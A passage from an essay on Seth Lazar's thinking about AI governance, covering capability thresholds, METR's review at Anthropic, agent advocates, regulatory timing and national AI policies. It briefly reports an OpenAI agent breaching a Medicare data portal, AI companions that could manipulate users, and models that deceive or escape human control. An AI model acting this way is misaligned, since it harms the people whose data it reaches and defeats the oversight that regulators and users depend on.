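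Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' scores aren't comparable, because each company uses its own code. He also argued that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this might be more dangerous. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The whole difference arose after pretraining, so Pachocki's measure would not detect it.

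Kaplan's reply supports the argument from expertise. If a parliament had written Pachocki's measure into law, companies could have stayed within the limit while building ever more capable models, and it took a specialist with private data to show how large the gap between the measure and actual capability could be. But Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor. He suggests placing outside evaluators in the companies, whereas The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays. Under OpenAI's current plan, the developers would choose the measure, agree on the limit, score themselves and decide when their safeguards were good enough. Everyone else could only comment, which is what Lazar and Pascal mean by inputs without control.

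Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spend eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around fifteen employees and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models.

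The visit gave the public information it would probably not have had otherwise. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called a figure above 2 plausible in the private version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

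Anthropic kept the right to remove any non-public information, though, and used it to cut most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic made the cuts because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. Fear of helping competitors is a fair reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from every public body. Under Lazar's publicity requirement, Anthropic could show it to elected representatives in private.

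Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent if they earn a fraction of what the employees at the next desk do and could apply for the same jobs. METR's reports, published seven weeks later, are somewhat better than he feared, because the reviewers openly disagreed with the company. His main objection still stands, since METR was there at Anthropic's invitation. Amodei's proposed law could address this objection if a regulator could punish a company for shutting evaluators out.

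### Agents for citizens, agents for platforms

In 2025, Lazar turned to language model agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out sequences of actions using software tools. That September, he and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, published an essay through the Knight Institute on how agents might affect democracies already in trouble. They identify four strains on these democracies: economic inequality, degraded public debate, corporate power, and elected leaders who use the law to dismantle checks on themselves.

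AI agents could make all four worse. Lazar and Cuéllar note that American employers pay more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If agents let those five companies collect additional revenue equal to a sixth of those wages and salaries, their revenue would double. Lazar and Cuéllar think popular self-rule can't survive special interests of that size.

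Agents would also bring new threats, including cheap, automated cyberattacks. Propaganda has mostly been one-way, without much success, but an AI companion could win someone's trust over months and then start to steer them, and could do so for millions of people at once. Lazar and Cuéllar admit that nobody yet knows how well this would work. They also worry that replacing officials, who can object to or refuse a president's orders, with agents built to follow instructions would remove a check on presidential power. This is also a problem for the public option, because a government that owned powerful AI would need courts and a legislature strong enough to stop it from misusing the technology.

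The essay gives a more hopeful account of agents designed for democracy. They could help people stick to their considered goals, shield them from surveillance and manipulation, or represent a community group at hearings it lacks the staff to attend. But having an agent speak for an excluded minority doesn't include that minority, because part of the value of participating comes from doing it oneself.

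Lazar and Cuéllar give priority to repairing courts, parliaments, parties and public-service media over any technical fix. They want immediate legal limits on using agents for surveillance and would make companies that sell AI companions prove that their products don't manipulate or harm users. They also call for research into which decisions people may hand to agents, since they think it would be dangerous to assume that an agent may do whatever a human delegate may lawfully do.

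Who controls an AI agent matters as much as what it is allowed to do. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people eventually to do most of what they now do online through a single digital concierge. By default, it will be a "platform agent", which a large technology company controls and designs to serve its interests. Someone who asks such an agent for a hotel may never learn which hotels it left out. After several years, it will have so much information about her that switching would mean starting again with an agent that has none.

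The alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user, as a lawyer should act only for a client. It could merge several social media feeds into one, or set up a group chat among friends who use different messaging services. It could also read an article, decide whether it is worth the price and, if not, provably forget it, so that the publisher loses nothing.

Such agents need capable models, and many of the best freely available ones come from platform companies, which are unlikely to let anyone use those models to take away their revenue. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public models and affordable computing power. Small companies could then build agents without a competitor's permission, which is a more definite purpose than the public option had in the AGI essay. Kapoor and colleagues also propose open technical standards and competition rules that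 stop platforms from blocking users' agents.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that a company could start out serving users and later stop, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They think agents have a better chance because agents can get around the network effects that protect platforms. A user whose agent can reach her friends on any service can leave a platform without persuading them to leave too.

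Even a perfectly loyal agent would give its user control only over her own affairs. Somebody would still have to govern the market in which billions of agents deal with one another. Kapoor and colleagues propose digital clearinghouses that would check agents' credentials, watch for fraud and collusion, and offer redress. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do one limited job. But a body that can shut an agent out of the market has governing power over the people who rely on that agent, and by Lazar's own standard it would need their authorisation.

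## What governments should regulate, and when

Legislation could give a clearinghouse at least some of that authority, and the binding oversight that Lazar and Pascal want for AGI would need legislation too. But Lazar has also accused governments of making rules too soon. In a 2024 interview with the AI company Imbue, *Seth Lazar, Australian National University*, he complained of "a bit of a mad dash to regulate for the sake of regulating".

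### The case against early rules

Lazar criticised the regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He thought fear of human extinction had helped to rush it through. He said people are drawn to this fear partly because it spares them hard moral questions, since almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. People worried about AI's present harms seemed to have allied with people worried about its distant future, producing rules for systems that nobody understood well enough to regulate successfully. He expected those rules either to become irrelevant or to limit the decentralisation of power.

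Lazar said in the same answer that his two examples, the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, both consisted mostly of material "intentionally designed to be fairly malleable", which governments could change over the next year or two. This is a large concession, because a hasty rule does much less harm if it is easy to rewrite.

On 12 March 2024, the day Imbue published the interview, Lazar's lab held a meeting on how seriously to take catastrophic AI risks, according to ANU's *Colloquium on AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2024). His abstract for it, in MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, separates the risks of existing AI systems and their incremental improvements from risks that depend on a scientific breakthrough. He would give priority to existing systems even if the stakes are lower, because people have to understand a technology before they can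 reduce its risks at a reasonable cost. In the meantime, he would build resilient institutions and research communities that can adapt as knowledge grows. According to an audience member's account, Higher Education Whisperer's *Catastrophic Risks in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that regulation could help with current and catastrophic risks together. The catastrophes he considered feasible included cyberattacks and new chemical and biological weapons.

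The AI Act is a good test of his worry about irrelevance. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the Act's drafters first tried to regulate AI mainly by its uses, but then came general-purpose models that people can use for almost anything. Negotiators added provisions for these models at the last minute, and nearly left them out because Germany, France and Italy had proposed exempting foundation models entirely. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* objected that companies such as OpenAI sell access to the models themselves, so the model is a product like any other. The proposal failed, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that providers of the most capable models must now report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

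The first version of the Act went out of date, as Lazar would have predicted, but legislators repaired it before it became law. The Act has also proved as malleable as he said, which has made it easy to delay as well as to improve. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, which can cause the present harms that Lazar considers most urgent.

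Lazar didn't explain in the interview how regulation would limit decentralisation, but a paper he co-wrote with 24 others, from two weeks earlier, suggests one way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) studies models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model decides alone how it may behave, whereas other people can change an open model to suit themselves. But the developer of an open model can't see how people use it or withdraw it once they have downloaded it. If a law required every developer to monitor its users and shut down a model that proved dangerous, OpenAI could comply, but a university that had published its model's weights could not. The law would in effect ban open models and leave decisions about acceptable behaviour to a few companies.

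The same facts also support regulating early, since nobody can undo an open release and users can train away a model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues replied that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. They found the research too weak to estimate this risk for most kinds of misuse, but thought it was low for some, including automated searches for software flaws.

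That judgement soon looked doubtful. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes concern in Washington and Brussels over Anthropic's Mythos model, launched in April 2026. The American government now singles out advanced models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Both a law and a decision to wait would be out of date if they were based on the evidence of early 2024.

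### The case against waiting

Regulators who act early don't know enough, but if they wait, they may no longer be able to change much. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A hospital that has spent five years fitting its appointments, records and staffing around one company's model will resist any rule that forces it to switch. By then the company will also have more money to spend on lobbying.

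Several experts made this case in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, a collection of reactions to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Jakob Foerster, an engineer, said regulators had been unprepared for the internet and social media and must not repeat the mistake. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had called it premature to legislate on AI. Ana Valdivia replied that it might already be too late. Brent Mittelstadt complained that researchers had spent a decade working out remedies for the harms of existing systems, and that governments were using frontier AI as an excuse not to adopt them.

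Lazar agrees with much of this. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that governments could reduce existing harms without waiting for a scientific advance. They asked why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it wouldn't do the hard work of dealing with the AI it already had. His objection to hasty regulation therefore applies to rules for foundation models, not to rules about how a bank or welfare agency uses an algorithm.

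Lazar's theory of power gives him less reason to delay regulation, even of foundation models, than most critics of hasty regulation have. While a parliament waits, AI companies continue to govern their users without proper authority. A clumsy law may do a poor job of directing power to the right ends, but the elected parliament that passes it has a better claim to hold power than the companies do.

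His best reply is that the companies may end up writing the law. The 2023 essay responded to a public statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies among others, that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar and his co-authors said that the regulations industry leaders had proposed would further cement those leaders' power. They added that if the signatories really thought their next models might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. This concern is a good reason to keep companies from drafting the rules but a weaker reason for delay, because the companies will probably have more influence over a law passed in five years than over one passed now.

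### Two White House documents and a reversal

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He set out eight principles, covering workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as safety, and gave officials 270 days to write guidelines for testing powerful models. He also required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government.

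The order defined these "dual-use foundation models" partly by what they might do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or escaping human control through deception. But it also required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters. A smaller model with the same abilities would have fallen outside the definition, and gaps like this can make a rule irrelevant.

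Valenzuela and Harding report that just over two weeks later, at the Stanford workshop, Lazar said the order took an existential-risk approach that could help with the divisions among people working on AI safety. That description fits the order's clause about escaping human control, but it is a poor description of the sections on workers and civil rights. By the time of the Imbue interview, he was blaming bad decisions on an apparent alliance between the same camps. He may have changed his mind, or thought all along that rules could unite the camps and still be premature.

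Lazar had no such doubts about a draft memo on the government's own use of AI, which the White House budget office released on 1 November 2023. In *Guardian Op-Ed*, a note his lab posted the day before the Imbue interview appeared, Lazar (2024) called the memo "excellent".

EPIC's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Use of AI in Government* sets out what the draft required. Each agency would appoint a Chief AI Officer and a board of senior officials to meet every quarter, and would publish information about its uses of AI. Where a system affected people's rights or safety, most agencies would also have to:

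- assess its purpose, data and likely risks;
- test it in real conditions and have someone independent evaluate it;
- monitor it every year;
- consult the communities it affected.

Lazar's praise is consistent with his doubts about the rush to regulate. Under the memo, the welfare agency with the fraud detector would have had to test the software on real cases and consult claimants before relying on it. Officials could do this without understanding how a neural network works, because the duties concern how an agency uses its software. The duties also apply to governing power, where Lazar's standards are strictest. But even under the memo, the vendor's engineers might have chosen the fraud threshold.

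Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The budget office issued the final version of the memo in March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025, under Trump, with a revised one that kept the Chief AI Officers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in an analysis that *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites, saw in the revision a bipartisan consensus on ideals for AI governance, but had serious questions about how agencies would carry it out. The memo, which covered software that agencies already used, survived the change of government better than the order, which dealt with frontier models. This fits Lazar's advice to start with systems people understand, though a single case is weak evidence.

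In June 2026, Trump signed his own executive order on frontier models. According to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's lead in technology. Under the new order, officials use a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing.

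Biden's order required reports from developers and covered civil rights, jobs and privacy, whereas Trump's review is voluntary and concentrates on national security. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden still expected that the review could become the basis for stronger oversight. Stronger oversight came ten days after Trump signed the order, but through export controls, which the Commerce Department used to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

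An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which models are too dangerous to release. In Lazar's theory, how the government decides also matters, and the American system does badly by that standard. Developers can't follow a secret threshold, and voters can't tell whether officials apply it fairly. Lazar's publicity requirement would at least oblige officials to explain the threshold to elected representatives.

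### The summit at Bletchley Park

Two days after Biden signed his order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety. The countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the declaration recognises their shared view of AI's risks and opportunities and the need to work together on frontier AI. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the state of the science.

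Lazar doesn't appear to have commented on the summit. His closest statement is a *Science* editorial from about four months earlier, in which he and Nelson asked on whose terms governments would define safety. The philosopher John Tasioulas, one of the Oxford experts, partly answered that question when he observed that the declaration stretched "safety" to include human rights and the United Nations' development goals. This made it broader than the technical agenda that Lazar and Nelson had criticised. Tasioulas added that turning such values into regulation would take serious democratic participation and could not be left to "technocratic elites".

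The summit's defenders compared it with doing nothing. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford, said the alternative was "nothing at all", and that an earlier generation had come to depend on technology built without security in mind. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) makes the same comparison with the early internet. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) described the agreement as an important step because so many governments had accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility". Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, credited Britain with bringing China into the discussion.

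Later events support the defenders, at least on institutions. By 2026, more than 100 experts were contributing to Bengio's report, and other countries were borrowing the British institute's methods. Sunak had already paid for research and put off legislation, which was much of what Lazar advised the following spring. But the declaration left companies free to build whatever they liked, so it did nothing to meet Lazar's demand for democratic control.

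### Australia

Lazar has said little in public about policy in Australia, where he taught for many years. At the colloquium in March 2024, someone asked what he would advise the federal government, which was about to trial Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in 50 agencies. He suggested a Chief AI Officer within an AI agency to oversee the trial, and an AI Safety Institute. *Professor Seth Lazar to Deliver Keynote Address at Australian AI Safety Forum* (Stone) announced his talk in Sydney on 7–8 November 2024, and *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (Nickels, 2024) lists him as a speaker, but neither includes what he argued. MINT Lab lists no submissions to Australian inquiries among his policy work.

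The Australian government has since created the institute Lazar asked for. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, under the National AI Plan of December 2025 existing regulators handle AI within their own fields, and the institute tests models and advises them. It has no regulatory powers. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, objects that the government dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails with almost no explanation, after two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate. The government followed the recommendation of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, to use existing regulation for particular applications, but not its recommendation to add new rules for frontier models.

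Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, told the 2026 forum that the time to deal with AI systems that cheat and deceive was while they were still in the laboratory, because by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of the risk (Charlton, *AI Safety Forum*). He didn't know that a month earlier an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer. The government didn't find out until September. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown. A duty to report serious incidents promptly, like the EU's, would have addressed the delay without requiring anyone to understand why the agent breached the portal.

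### Deciding on AGI before anyone understands it

Lazar's doubts about early regulation seem to conflict with his and Pascal's demand, made the same year, that the public decide whether anyone may build AGI. If nobody understood the language models of 2024 well enough to regulate them, voters could hardly have understood AGI, which was still hypothetical.

Lazar already held both views in 2023. In the essay that attacked industry's proposals, he, Howard and Narayanan endorsed the precautionary principle, which favours acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. They also asked whether "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all" existed anywhere.

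The two views are compatible, because refusing a technology takes less knowledge than regulating it well. A town can turn down a chemical plant without knowing how to design a safety valve. If it accepts the plant, somebody has to write a standard for the valves, and a bad standard could make the plant more dangerous. A town that doesn't know enough to write a good standard therefore has reason to wait before writing one, and also to reject or at least postpone the plant.

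A vote to refuse AGI would be hard to enforce, because a ban needs a definition of what it forbids. If a legislature limits the computing power that companies may use in training, better methods will let them reach the same ability with less. For instance, if those methods halve the computing power required each year, a company will need only an eighth as much after three years. A limit on ability is harder to evade, but somebody must test every model, including open ones that anyone can train further. The tester would have great power over the field, and might have to stop the release of open models altogether. Lazar warned about both dangers, irrelevance and centralisation, in the Imbue interview. A vote to build AGI wouldn't avoid them, because he and Pascal would then require deep oversight.

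Lazar's original position has become harder to hold. In 2024, he could put existing systems first and leave AGI for later. Now that his own lab says AGI exists under some definitions, the most powerful models are existing systems, and by his test they deserve priority. But they have improved so fast that each generation may arrive before anyone has understood the last, so if governments had to understand a model before regulating it, they might never start.

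Governments can, however, impose some duties on companies whose technology they don't yet understand. They can make companies report serious incidents, admit outside testers and warn a regulator before starting a large training run. They can also give the regulator power to order a temporary halt. None of this requires setting technical standards in advance, and the reports would give regulators the knowledge to set them later. The scheme could expire after two years unless the legislature voted to renew it. Lazar hasn't proposed such a scheme, but it fits his call for institutions that adapt as knowledge grows. To protect open models, the duty to report incidents could fall on whoever runs a model instead of whoever published its weights.

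A temporary halt would only postpone the question that Lazar and Pascal want the public to answer. When the halt ended, the legislature would have to decide whether to let development continue, probably still without understanding the technology as well as it would like.
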